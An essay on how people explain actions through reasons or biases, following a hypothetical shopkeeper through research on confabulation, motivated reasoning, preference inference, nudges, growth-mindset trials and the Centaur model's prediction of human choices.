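Bortolotti imagines three people who pick the right-hand stockings and say that they are the brightest. Sylvia sees them as brighter, perhaps because of their position, and chooses them for that reason. She is wrong that they are brighter, but she correctly reports why she chose them. Roberto picks them because of their position and only afterwards comes up with brightness as the reason. Swati thinks the interviewer is asking what is good about the pair, so she looks for something good to say about it. Bortolotti thinks most people in the study were like Roberto, but allows that some may have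 been like Sylvia or Swati. Because all three give the same answer, the experiment can't show which of them a participant resembles.

Even Roberto is not a good model for Maria. He had a reason to choose a pair, because the interviewer had asked him to, but the pairs were identical, so he had no reason to choose the one he did. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser call this picking in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). We do it whenever we take a tin from a shelf of identical tins. We should expect people to have no reason for their pick in such cases, and we can't infer from this that they lack reasons when the options differ as much as keeping a shop and closing it.

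The swapped photographs are stronger evidence of misreporting, because nobody can remember why they chose a face they rejected. But they don't show whether people had a reason for their original choice. Some apparently did, since they went on talking about a smile that was no longer in the picture.

Other results that seem to show people acting without reasons are also compatible with their having reasons. Nisbett and Wilson had students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later asked them to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, almost no one mentioned the word pairs, and some said that their mothers used Tide. But if 10% would have given the expected answer anyway, about half of those who gave it did not need the word pair. For the other half, the word pair may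 have brought to mind a brand they knew because their mothers used it.

Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people were less likely to help a stranger in distress when others were present, yet the people they studied persistently denied that this had affected them. Latané and Darley suggested that witnesses take one another's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, or assume that someone else will act. A witness who says "I didn't think it was serious" may then be reporting her reason correctly without realizing that it came from seeing how calm the others looked.

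The evidence therefore supports the claim that people misreport their reasons, at least when the options barely differ or when they would not think of the influence as a reason, but not the claim that people generally have no reasons. People report the considerations they actually weighed fairly well. So the sister can put some trust in Maria when she says that the promise mattered. She should be more careful when Maria says that the savings did not, because spending them may have changed how Maria remembers her father's words, perhaps without her knowing it. Researchers have also tried to infer people's reasons from their choices alone, but this has its own difficulties.

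### Explaining ourselves and other people

Maria talks about her promise, while her friend talks about a tendency. In *How the Mind Explains Behavior* (2004), the psychologist Bertram Malle describes these as two ways people ordinarily explain actions. A reason explanation gives the beliefs and wishes the person acted on, as in "she promised her father". A causal-history explanation gives something that lay behind those reasons, such as character, upbringing or culture, and the person need not have been aware of it. Examples are "she grew up in that shop" and "she's the loyal type". Someone who offers a causal history is saying where Maria's reasons came from, and can agree that she had them. Many everyday remarks about bias are causal-history explanations.

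Older theories sorted explanations by whether the cause lay in the person or in the situation. In 1971 Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's by their character, and psychologists came to treat this as well established. Malle (2006) pooled 173 studies in *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* and found average differences between −0.016 and 0.095 of a standard deviation, where psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. The expected pattern appeared for bad events but reversed for good ones, so people may have favoured explanations that made them look good.

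The same reason can fall on either side of the old division. A man who says he bought a house because the street was quiet seems to cite the situation, but if he says he wanted a quiet street, he seems to cite himself. In 2007, Malle, Joshua Knobe and Sarah Nelson ran six studies that used Malle's categories instead. People gave relatively more reasons for their own actions and relatively more causal histories for other people's. The researchers found signs that this is partly because people know their own reasons better and partly because they cite reasons to look sensible.

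People also explain groups differently from individuals. In work with Matthew O'Laughlin, Malle found that people use more causal histories when explaining what groups do, especially loose collections of people who do not act together. That makes sense, since a thousand shopkeepers who keep failing shops open too long have different reasons and perhaps one tendency in common. It is a mistake to apply the group explanation to one shopkeeper and stop asking what she had in mind.

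### Does calling an opponent biased answer the argument?

People more readily see bias in others' judgments than in their own. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described several biases to students and to travellers at an airport. On average, people said they were less prone to these biases than others were. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves above average on various qualities read how a bias could have inflated such ratings, and most still insisted theirs were accurate. In another study, students who had done well or badly on a test judged how valid the test was. They thought their partner's verdict was self-serving, but didn't think so of their own, which was just as convenient.

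The surveys did not measure how biased anyone was, so some of these people may really have been less biased than most. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested this in 2012 with classic reasoning problems. People did no better on the problems if they saw themselves as at least as biased as others, and more able people had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots.

In 2007, Pronin and Matthew Kugler traced the bias blind spot to people's trust in introspection. People judge whether others are biased by looking at what they do, but they judge themselves by searching their own thoughts for a biased motive, which they usually do not find. If a bias can work unconsciously, failing to find it this way is weak evidence that it is absent. After reading about how much of mental life is unconscious, participants no longer claimed to be less biased than their peers. Nisbett and Wilson's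 findings may be more useful as a warning against relying on introspection to rule out bias than as a general theory of human action.

In *When Disagreement Gets Ugly*, Kathleen Kennedy and Pronin (2008) found that people saw those who disagreed with them as biased, and that the more biased they thought an opponent was, the more they favoured confrontation over cooperation. When the researchers led people to see an adversary as biased, those people responded more aggressively, which made them seem biased to others and less worth cooperating with. Kennedy and Pronin describe a spiral in which each side's conduct confirms the other's suspicion. The evidence comes from laboratory studies, so it doesn't show how many real disputes get worse in this way.

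It is also circular to infer that someone is biased because he disagrees with you, and then to use the bias as evidence that he is wrong, since the inference already assumed he was wrong. C. S. Lewis mocked this reasoning in a 1940s essay called *Bulverism*. Its imaginary hero, Ezekiel Bulver, hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man. Even if she is right about why he says it, his claim about triangles is true.

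How much a charge of bias matters depends on how much we are relying on someone's word. If a scientist paid by a drug company reports that a trial went well, the payment is a good reason to ask whether she left out any patients. It does not show that she did, and it is irrelevant to a calculation that anyone can check.

Maria does both. When she says that she promised her father, she gives a reason that her friend can examine. He could argue that her father never meant to hold her to a promise that would ruin her, or that she has already done enough to keep it. If he says instead that she is suffering from sunk-cost bias, he has not answered her argument. But when she tells him that trade will pick up by the spring, and that she can feel it after twenty years behind the counter, she offers only her judgement. Evidence that the money she has spent is influencing that judgement would then be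 a good reply.

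## Can choices alone show whether a bias or a different view of the situation is at work?

Since Maria could be wrong about her own reasons, her friend and her sister might ignore what she says and look only at what she does. Economists often do this, and call it revealed preference. They assume that people choose rationally and infer what people want from what they choose. But the friend thinks Maria is not choosing rationally. Without the assumption that she is, her choice fits very different accounts of what she wants.

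### Three descriptions of one shopkeeper

Suppose again that the refit cost Maria $50,000 and that the shop loses $1,000 a month. The sister thinks that Maria counts money correctly and that keeping her promise is worth $1,500 a month to her. The friend thinks that she cares only about money, but that each month she counts closing as throwing away 3% of the refit, which is also $1,500. A perverse neighbour suggests that Maria would like to lose money, would like even more to break her promise, and reliably picks whichever option she likes less. Each description gives the two options a score for the month:

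| Whose description | Staying open | Closing | Maria picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister | −1,000 + 1,500 = 500 | 0 | the higher score |
| Friend | −1,000 | −1,500 | the higher score |
| Neighbour | 1,000 − 1,500 = −500 | 0 | the lower score |

Maria stays open under all three descriptions. The neighbour's description fits her choice only because it reverses everything in the sister's. If Maria wanted to lose money, did not care about the promise and always defeated her own wishes, she would close.

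Watching Maria for longer may not show which description is right. Every description predicts that she would stay open if the losses grew to $1,400 a month and close if they grew to $1,600. With a cheaper refit, the friend's and the sister's descriptions would predict different choices, since only the friend's mentions the refit. But the sister could then say that Maria feels more bound by her promise the more she has put into her father's shop, and her description would fit again.

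### Why the simplest description is no help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is general. They were writing about computer programs that learn what people want by watching them, but they point out that human observers face the same problem.

R stands for a person's values, p for their procedure for turning values into choices, and π for the full pattern of their choices. A pair of p and R fits the person if p(R) = π. In the friend's description of Maria, R contains only money and p contains the sunk-cost bias. In the sister's description, R contains money and the promise, and p picks the best option.

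The first theorem is that every set of values fits every pattern of choices π, given a suitable procedure for turning values into choices. The proof uses a procedure that ignores the values and always produces π. Choices alone therefore cannot rule out any values, even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

Scientists often face data that many theories fit, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument that the rule fails here has four steps:

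1. Applying a procedure to a set of values takes only a short program. Anyone who has a pair that fits can therefore produce the choices with little extra work, so no pair can be much simpler than the choices themselves.
2. Some empty pairs are hardly more complicated than the choices. In one, Maria has no values and just does what she does. In another, she values doing exactly what she does, and picks what she values most.
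3. These empty pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. A sensible pair has to contain more, because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it operates.

They support the last step by citing an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible description would have to include such details. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, across cultures and sometimes from one day to the next, and the description would have to take sides.

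We also can't use simplicity to tell a sensible description from its opposite. Let −p be the procedure that reverses a set of values before applying p to them, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed pair (−p, −R) fits whenever (p, R) does. Two minus signs barely lengthen a program, so the neighbour's description is about as simple as the sister's.

The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, one in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. They call the last of the four steps a conjecture, and support it with examples because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible pair. The point about minus signs is enough to show that simplicity cannot pick out the sensible description, and it does not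 depend on that conjecture.

Their procedures are also functions, which give the choice for each set of values but not the steps in between. Evidence about the steps could therefore rule out descriptions that fit all of Maria's choices. If she never thought about the refit when she did the accounts, the friend's description would be hard to defend. But someone would still have to decide which of the things going on in her mind counted as wanting something.

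The ambiguity matters most to anyone who wants to act on Maria's behalf. If a helper believed the friend and persuaded Maria to close, but the sister were right, Maria would be worse off by the equivalent of $500 a month. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever a helper does, some set of values that fits the person's choices would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

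### Assuming that people make sense

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not learn these from observation alone. Estimating from someone's behaviour how they understand a situation requires the same sort of assumptions.

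Davidson had already argued for one such assumption, the principle of charity. Under this principle, an interpreter makes sense of other people by taking their beliefs to be mostly consistent and mostly true, by the interpreter's own standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* treats these as two principles, coherence and correspondence. Charity allows for mistakes that we can explain. *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative* (Grüne-Yanoff 2008) uses Davidson's example of a man who sees a ketch and believes that it is a yawl, a similar boat with its smaller mast further back. He need not be irrational, since his eyesight may be failing, or a normally reliable friend may have misinformed him about the difference.

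In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett made the related proposal that we can often explain and predict what something does by treating it as having beliefs and desires, as when a player expects a chess computer to protect its queen. Dennett called this the intentional stance. Someone who takes it works out what the thing ought to believe and want in its position, then predicts that it will act rationally.

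Davidson and Dennett thought that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense only for a creature that is largely rational. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, objected that this would settle by definition what psychologists were trying to find out by experiment. If we can describe people as having beliefs only when they reason well, no experiment could show them reasoning badly, because any apparent error would only show that we had described them wrongly. Yet we describe bad reasoning without difficulty. Suppose Maria sells a $12 hammer, takes a $20 note and hands back $7. She knew the price and saw the note but subtracted wrongly. In *Rationality and Charity* (1983), Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett argue that psychologists and economists may have good reasons for interpreting people as irrational, and that it can even be legitimate to translate someone's words as contradictory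 or absurd.

The same objection applies to the quarrel over Maria. The principle of charity rules out the neighbour's description, which makes Maria wrong about everything. But a strong version of the principle would always favour the sister's description over the friend's, whatever Maria did. Stanovich similarly complains that critics can excuse any error on a reasoning test.

Grüne-Yanoff suggests a weaker requirement, that an explanation make an action intelligible but not necessarily rational. In a well-known puzzle, people see four cards showing A, B, 2 and 3, and are asked to check the rule that any card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. They need to turn over the A and the 3, since an A behind the 3 would break the rule, but most turn over only the A. We can explain this by supposing that they reason from "this is an A" to "there must be an even number behind it",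 but not from "this is an odd number" to "there can't be an A behind it". This explanation makes their choice intelligible, even though the reasoning is poor.

Grüne-Yanoff adds that the way of reasoning we attribute to someone must be general and must exclude some behaviour. This rules out the explanation that Maria does whatever she does because she values doing it, which would fit any behaviour. It does not rule out the neighbour's description, which excludes exactly the same behaviour as the sister's. Grüne-Yanoff accepts that we can never fully determine a person's beliefs and desires from their behaviour. He proposes that we start by assuming rationality and change the assumption when its predictions fail, choosing between the alternatives by criteria such as simplicity and plausibility. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, simplicity will not be enough, and the choice will depend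 mostly on plausibility.

### When the same news drives people apart

Psychologists and political scientists have the same difficulty when they study politically motivated reasoning, a bias toward interpreting information in whatever way suits one's political side. The rival explanation is that people on different sides already believe different things and are responding sensibly to the news as they see it.

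Suppose that Ann and Ben each think there is a 50% chance that a new law has reduced murders. A newspaper reports that it has. They both assume that, on this subject, the paper either always tells the truth or always states the opposite of the truth. Ann is 80% sure that it tells the truth, and Ben is 40% sure. By Bayes' rule, each should compare the two ways in which the paper could have come to print this report:

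- For Ann, the chance that the law worked and the paper is truthful is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The chance that the law failed and the paper is lying is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. She should now be 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 80% sure that the law worked.
- For Ben, the corresponding figures are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. He should now be 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 40% sure.

They started out agreeing, read the same report, and changed their beliefs in opposite directions without either making an error. This happens only if Ben is quite suspicious of the paper. If he thought it was as likely to be truthful as not, he would ignore the report and stay at 50%.

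What people already believe about the law should also affect what they think of the paper. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben are both 50% sure the paper is truthful, but before the report Ann was 80% sure the law worked and Ben only 20% sure. The same rule now makes Ann 80% sure the paper is truthful and Ben 20% sure. To an outsider, each seems to trust the news only when it suits them. The calculation does not show that their starting beliefs were reasonable, and motives may have shaped them.

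The political scientist Andrew Little turned this into a general result in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. In a common model of how motives affect belief, anyone with a political motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unbiased person with different starting beliefs who would believe exactly the same things after any news. So comparing how the two sides respond to information cannot reveal motivated reasoning. For the same reason, finding starting beliefs that would make someone's response rational is no evidence that they lack a motive.

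### What is wrong with the usual experiments

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two common experimental designs. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but switch its conclusion to suit one party or the other. In the other, they keep the information the same and switch which party endorses it. When people respond according to their politics, they seem to be reasoning from a motive. That inference is sound only if the switch affects their reasoning solely through their motives, and Tappin and colleagues argue that it often changes other things too.

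*Bayesian or biased?* (2020) discusses a study in which the law professor Dan Kahan asked Americans to judge whether a short test measured open-minded thinking. Some read that people who accept climate change scored higher on it, and others read that sceptics did. Participants on the left thought the test more valid when they were told that people who accept climate change scored higher, and participants on the right thought so when they were told that sceptics did. The gap was widest among people who had done well on the test themselves. Many researchers concluded that clever people are especially good at defending their side. But someone on the left may already believe, from what they have read and seen, that people who accept climate change are more open-minded. A test that gives the opposite result should look less trustworthy to them, as the newspaper did to Ben.

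People's stated opinion of evidence may also differ from its effect on their beliefs. In a 1987 study by Ziva Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than others of research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. Yet they substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

### Designs with a right answer

Tappin and colleagues tried to avoid both problems. In their first study, 501 Americans judged how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true, and then saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that it was correct two times in three. Later they judged the statements again. From each person's starting belief and the reliability of the signal, the researchers could calculate what the person should now believe. Someone who was 60% sure of a statement and then saw TRUE should become 75% sure. Across two studies, people who did better on a test of reflective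 thinking came closer to the correct figure, and the researchers found little evidence that these people leaned further towards their own party. This counts against the theory that clever people are more biased, but it does not show that nobody is biased.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, gave people news from which an unbiased person would learn nothing about its source. He asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, on subjects such as crime under President Obama. For each question, they gave the figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying either that the true answer was higher than their figure or that it was lower. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they had to judge which. Since they had just said that "higher" and "lower" were equally likely, neither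 message should have told them anything about the source.

On average, participants in Thaler's experiment thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than one that did not. The difference was clear on eight of the nine political topics, and the finding held in a new sample a year later. Confidence in their party cannot easily explain this, because participants who thought their party was usually right should already have allowed for that in their estimates. The design assumes that participants reported their true estimates, but Thaler found that misreporting was unlikely to explain the result.

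Because these signals are unlike most political news, *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) used real information about real ballot measures. The study relied on the principle that the order in which an unbiased person learns two things should not affect their final belief. In Bayesian terms, each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log odds, and the sum is the same in any order. But a motive can distort how someone reads an argument only if they already have that motive when they read it.

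In the first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six measures, including one to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. For each measure, they read an argument for or against it and learned which party's politicians supported it. Support from their own party raised their willingness to vote for the measure by about 12 percentage points, roughly twice the effect of a favourable argument. It made no detectable difference whether they learned about the party before or after reading the argument, and any effect in the direction that motivated reasoning predicts was very small at most. A study that hadn't varied the order might have attributed the effect of party support to partisan bias.

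In the second experiment, another 1,500 people had to write an argument for or against a measure, with a bonus for persuasiveness. Those who learned their side only after reading the information ended up about 7 points more favourable if they had to argue for the measure than if they had to argue against it. For those who knew their side beforehand, the gap was almost 12 points. Knowing their side in advance seems to have affected how they took in the information.

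Little and Nunnari conclude that political motivated reasoning is less common than people think, and that arguing may matter more than party loyalty. Thaler's results suggest that loyalty can have an effect without any arguing. The topics may explain the difference, since he asked about matters on which the parties publicly disagree, while Little and Nunnari chose measures with supporters in both parties. Their test would also miss a motive that shaped people's starting beliefs but no longer had any effect, which they say almost no design could detect. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) compare how people respond to information they learn as fact and to the same information presented as a hypothetical. According to Little and Nunnari, people changed their minds less in response to the facts than to the hypotheticals, particularly when the facts were unfavourable. This is evidence of a motive only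 if people found the facts as believable as they were supposed to find the hypotheticals.

### Releasing Maria, or refunding her

All these designs add something to the record of people's choices, such as a known starting belief, a signal of known accuracy or a change in the order of events. The friend and the sister could do something similar in Maria's case by changing one of the two things they disagree about.

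Suppose again that Maria's brother passes on their father's message releasing her from the promise. On the sister's description, the promise no longer adds $1,500 to the score for staying open, so Maria closes. On the friend's description, closing still looks to her like throwing away $1,500 a month, so she stays open. Now suppose instead that the promise still binds her, but the builder refunds half the cost of the refit because of faulty work. On the friend's description, she now closes, because the apparent waste falls to $750 a month, which is less than the monthly loss. On the sister's description, she stays open.

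Maria may care about having given her word or about disappointing people who expect her to keep it, and the brother's message might affect both. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated these motives by giving some players in a game a new partner after they had made a promise. The new partner had received a similar promise from someone else, and so had similar expectations, but the player had not given this partner their word. Vanberg found that other people's expectations could not account for the effect of promises. Similarly, Maria's family could tell her either that nobody expects her to carry on or that her father had released her from her promise. If only the news about her father would lead her to close, she was probably keeping her word to him.

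Changing who paid for the refit is a less reliable test than reducing its cost. In *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, a set of eight experiments with 6,076 people, participants also let costs that other people had borne affect their choices, and how close they were to the person who had paid made no difference. So the friend can't assume that Maria would feel free to close if an insurer or her brother had paid. She might stay open because of her brother's money, and the friend could still call that a sunk-cost bias.

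Some of these results suggest that concern for other people is part of what researchers have called the sunk-cost effect. *Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste* reports four experiments in which people persisted more after someone else had put in effort, even when none of that effort would go to waste. One of the experiments indicated that they were responding to what others expected of them. In *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, people also persisted more when they believed their partner could see their choices. Someone who carries on because a partner is watching or counting on them has a reason that Maria's sister would recognise.

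No change of this kind could rule out the neighbour's description, because that description reverses every part of the sister's and so always predicts the same choice as hers. To reject it, the friend and the sister have to assume that Maria usually does what she wants to do. They also have to assume that a refund does not change how strongly she feels bound by the promise. Most people would accept the first assumption, and asking Maria and watching how she takes the news would help to check the second. If she stays open after both the message and a full refund, the friend and the sister are both wrong, or have at least left something out, perhaps that she likes running the shop.

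## Which kind of explanation predicts behaviour better and helps to change it?

Suppose Maria wants help with her shop instead of an explanation. If her friend is right, it might help her to agree now that the shop will close after three more losing months unless she signs a form to keep it open. If her sister is right, talking about what their father would have wanted might help more. Policymakers and psychologists have tried both kinds of help on large numbers of people, though mostly with savings, health and school grades. On the interventionist account, these trials also test the explanations behind them, since each tries to change behaviour by changing its supposed cause.

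### Defaults

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that makes one option more likely without banning the others or making them more expensive. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein popularized the idea in *Nudge* (2008). According to *Beyond Discrete Choices*, nudges strategically use biases and rules of thumb, such as status quo bias, the tendency to stay with whatever is already in place.

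The best-known nudge is the default, which is what happens to people who do nothing. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea described an American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. New employees could leave the plan and earlier ones could join it, yet 86% of the new employees took part, against 49% of those hired shortly before the change. Many also kept the company's low default savings rate, which few earlier employees had chosen. James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed nine such plans and found a smaller long-run gain. People often changed jobs and withdrew the money, so automatic enrolment raised saving by only about 0.6% of income.

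Status quo bias is only one possible reason why defaults work. Staying enrolled in a pension saves filling in a form, and someone with no opinion about pensions may sensibly take the default as the employer's advice. Craig McKenzie and two colleagues found in 2006 that people do read defaults as recommendations. To the extent that a default works in these ways, employees who keep it are not departing from any norm.

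### How much nudges change

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies with over 2.1 million participants. It reported an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, later corrected to 0.43. An effect of that size would raise the share of people making a choice from half to about two thirds. Nudges that rearranged the options, as defaults do, worked better than those that gave people information or helped them carry out their intentions.

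Journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect, and a small study can find a statistically significant one only if the effect looks large. If many failures go unpublished, the small studies in print tend to report bigger effects than the large ones. Mertens and colleagues saw signs of this but judged them moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought them severe. When they reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of how results go missing, the overall effect fell to 0.04. The effect was zero for nudges that gave information and 0.12 for those that rearranged the options, though for the latter anything from zero to 0.43 was plausible. They also found that effects differed between studies by more than chance would explain in every area except finance, so some nudges may work even if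 the average one does not. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used another correction and also got an average of about zero.

A September 2026 reply, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive, while models centred on zero imply that about as many nudges backfire as work. Under these models, the mismatch arises because researchers found the backfiring nudges but did not publish them. But the same pattern would appear if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. The reply estimates that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly.

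This is a fair criticism of the headline that nudges do not work. The same reply reports that, even on the critics' models, the nudges with positive effects have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44. These averages are less reassuring, because effects scattered evenly around zero would also have a positive average if the negative half were left out. An official who cannot tell beforehand whether a new nudge will have a positive effect should expect the average for all nudges.

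The average is hard to interpret anyway. One of the pooled studies tested larger portions in a cafeteria and found an effect of 3.08 standard deviations, mainly because so many customers ate everything on the plate that the amounts eaten hardly varied. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticised averaging such different studies into one number.

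DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem of missing results by collecting every trial that two of the largest American nudge units had run. These units test nudges for governments, for example by rewording letters. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, an increase of 8% over the comparison groups. In academic journals the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the kinds of nudge.

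An extra 1.4 percentage points is worth having when a letter costs almost nothing, since a mailing to a million people would lead 14,000 more of them to act. But the gain is much smaller than the effects reported in published trials. Reviews of particular uses are similarly mixed. *Nudging to increase the uptake of cancer screening* (2026) found effects that were generally positive but varied a good deal.

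The bias explanation would be more useful if it predicted which nudges would work. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) sorted nudges by the mental process they act on. The average effect was 0.28, and the largest, 0.52, came from nudges that changed how much effort an option takes. But making something easier gives anyone a reason to do it, biased or not. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports that nudges work equally well whether people decide automatically or after reflection, and that their effect depends on whether a person already wanted the option. This counts against the theory that nudges exploit automatic habits, and suggests that many of them help people do what they already had some reason to do.

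### What a setback means

A pupil who fails her first algebra test may conclude that she has no talent for maths, so more work seems pointless, or that she hasn't learned the method yet. The psychologist Carol Dweck calls the belief that ability can develop a growth mindset. Some researchers have tried to teach this belief in less than an hour, hoping that pupils will then see later failures as a sign that they have more to learn.

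David Yeager and colleagues ran the largest test in the United States, published in 2019 as *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement*. They gave 12,490 pupils, mostly aged 14 or 15, two online sessions of about 25 minutes each. The 65 schools came from a random sample of the country's public schools. Half of the pupils read that the brain grows stronger through hard work and wrote advice for younger pupils who were struggling. The others learned about the brain without the message about ability. Among lower-achieving pupils, those who had done the exercise finished the year with average grades 0.10 points higher than the others, on a scale where an A is worth 4. The share with an average of D or F was about five percentage points lower.

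The exercise had little effect on grades in the highest-achieving schools. It also had less effect in schools where pupils avoided hard work, which the researchers measured by letting the comparison group choose between easy and difficult maths problems. Perhaps a pupil can believe that struggling is how people learn and still give up when her friends laugh at anyone who tries. But the researchers could not randomly assign these habits to schools, and schools where pupils avoid difficult problems probably differ in other ways too.

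Critics doubt that such exercises do much anywhere. Brooke Macnamara and Alexander Burgoyne (2023) pooled 63 studies with 97,672 participants and found an average effect on achievement of 0.05 standard deviations, which was no longer significant after they corrected for publication bias. In the six studies they considered best, the effect was 0.02. Researchers with a financial interest in growth mindset also reported larger effects than others. Defenders answer that the theory expects gains mainly among low-achieving pupils, and that averaging over all pupils hides these gains. This answer has some merit in Yeager's case, because his team had said before the analysis that they would look at lower-achieving pupils. But it could become an excuse if, whenever an exercise failed, researchers searched for a group that had benefited.

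Another exercise concerns belonging. New university students often wonder whether they fit in, particularly if few others there share their background, and a lonely lunch or a harsh comment on an essay may seem to prove that they don't. In the exercise, students read older students' accounts of having the same worries at first and getting over them, and then write about their own experience. In a study of only 92 people, Gregory Walton and Geoffrey Cohen (2011) reported that the exercise improved Black students' grades over three years.

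In *Where and with whom does a brief social-belonging intervention promote progress in college?* (2023), Walton and colleagues tested an online version with 26,911 students at 22 American institutions. It took under half an hour, and students did it before they arrived. It increased the share who completed their first year full-time, especially in groups that had tended to do worse. The researchers estimated that if 749 similar institutions used it, about 12,000 more of their roughly one million new students each year would complete their first year full-time.

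The exercise worked only where a student's group had a real chance to belong. The researchers judged this by how much members of the group who had not done the exercise came to feel at home at that institution. Where few of them did, the assurance that the worry would pass was largely false and did not help. This limits what anyone can achieve by changing how a person interprets a situation. Telling Maria that her father would have released her from the promise may help if it is true, but it probably would not help much if her brother made it up.

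The two approaches are closer in strength than their supporters sometimes suggest. Both produce small average gains that vary from place to place, and researchers can't yet reliably predict where the gains will be larger. The exercises have the advantage that a pupil who has changed her view of failure can use it in situations nobody arranged, whereas a default affects a single choice. However, it is harder to show why the exercises work. In both trials the comparison groups did an exercise too, so attention alone can't explain the result, but a pupil's grades might rise because the message cheered her up rather than because she read her next bad mark differently.

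### Centaur

Both kinds of explanation have a mixed record in predicting choices. Prospect theory predicted that students would want a larger prize for risking $100 than they actually did, and in some experiments people contributed less to a game with "Community" in its name than to the same game under another name. A computer program that uses neither kind of explanation has predicted choices better on many laboratory tasks.

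In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur from Llama, a large language model, which is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word. They trained Llama further on records of 60,092 people making more than 10 million choices in 160 psychological experiments. The records described each person's session in ordinary English, including the instructions, what the person saw and what they chose.

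The researchers held back data from a tenth of the participants and had Centaur assign a probability to each of their choices, given everything the person had seen and done up to then. On average (using the geometric mean), it gave the choice the person made a probability of about 64%. Llama without the extra training gave it 56%. Psychologists' own models for particular experiments, including a version of prospect theory, gave it 57%, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. The comparison put the older models at some disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each person separately, and here the same settings were used for everyone. But Centaur also did well on experiments it had not been trained on, such as a familiar task with magic carpets in place of spaceships.

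Centaur might predict a person's next choice from the problem they face, or only from their past choices. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), Xie and Zhu removed the task description and left the past choices, and Centaur still beat the specialised models. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Liu and Ding replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order always to answer J. A program that followed this order would have predicted J every time and done badly, because the participants had received different instructions. Centaur did worse than with the original instructions, but still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.

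Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. Their test can't quite show this, because the text given to Centaur still contained the participant's earlier choices, and many of those went against the new instruction to choose J. Someone reading that record might reasonably decide that the participant was ignoring the instruction and would keep ignoring it. A better test would give real people the changed instructions and see whether Centaur could predict their choices.

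Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same records and removed information step by step in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When the researchers also replaced what participants had seen, and the results of their choices, with vague phrases such as "a shape", the models did worse than guessing. So these models rely on the details of the problem and not just on habits in people's answers. The result does not show that the details are always needed, because the models weren't trained on such vague records and may have made confident but wrong predictions about them.

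The small models also show that Centaur's accuracy on new participants in familiar experiments does not depend on its size, since a model with less than a hundredth as many parameters did as well. On unfamiliar experiments, larger models still had a clear advantage, but only three of the fourteen beat the best model not trained on human choices. Much of the success therefore depends on training with data from people doing the same kind of task.

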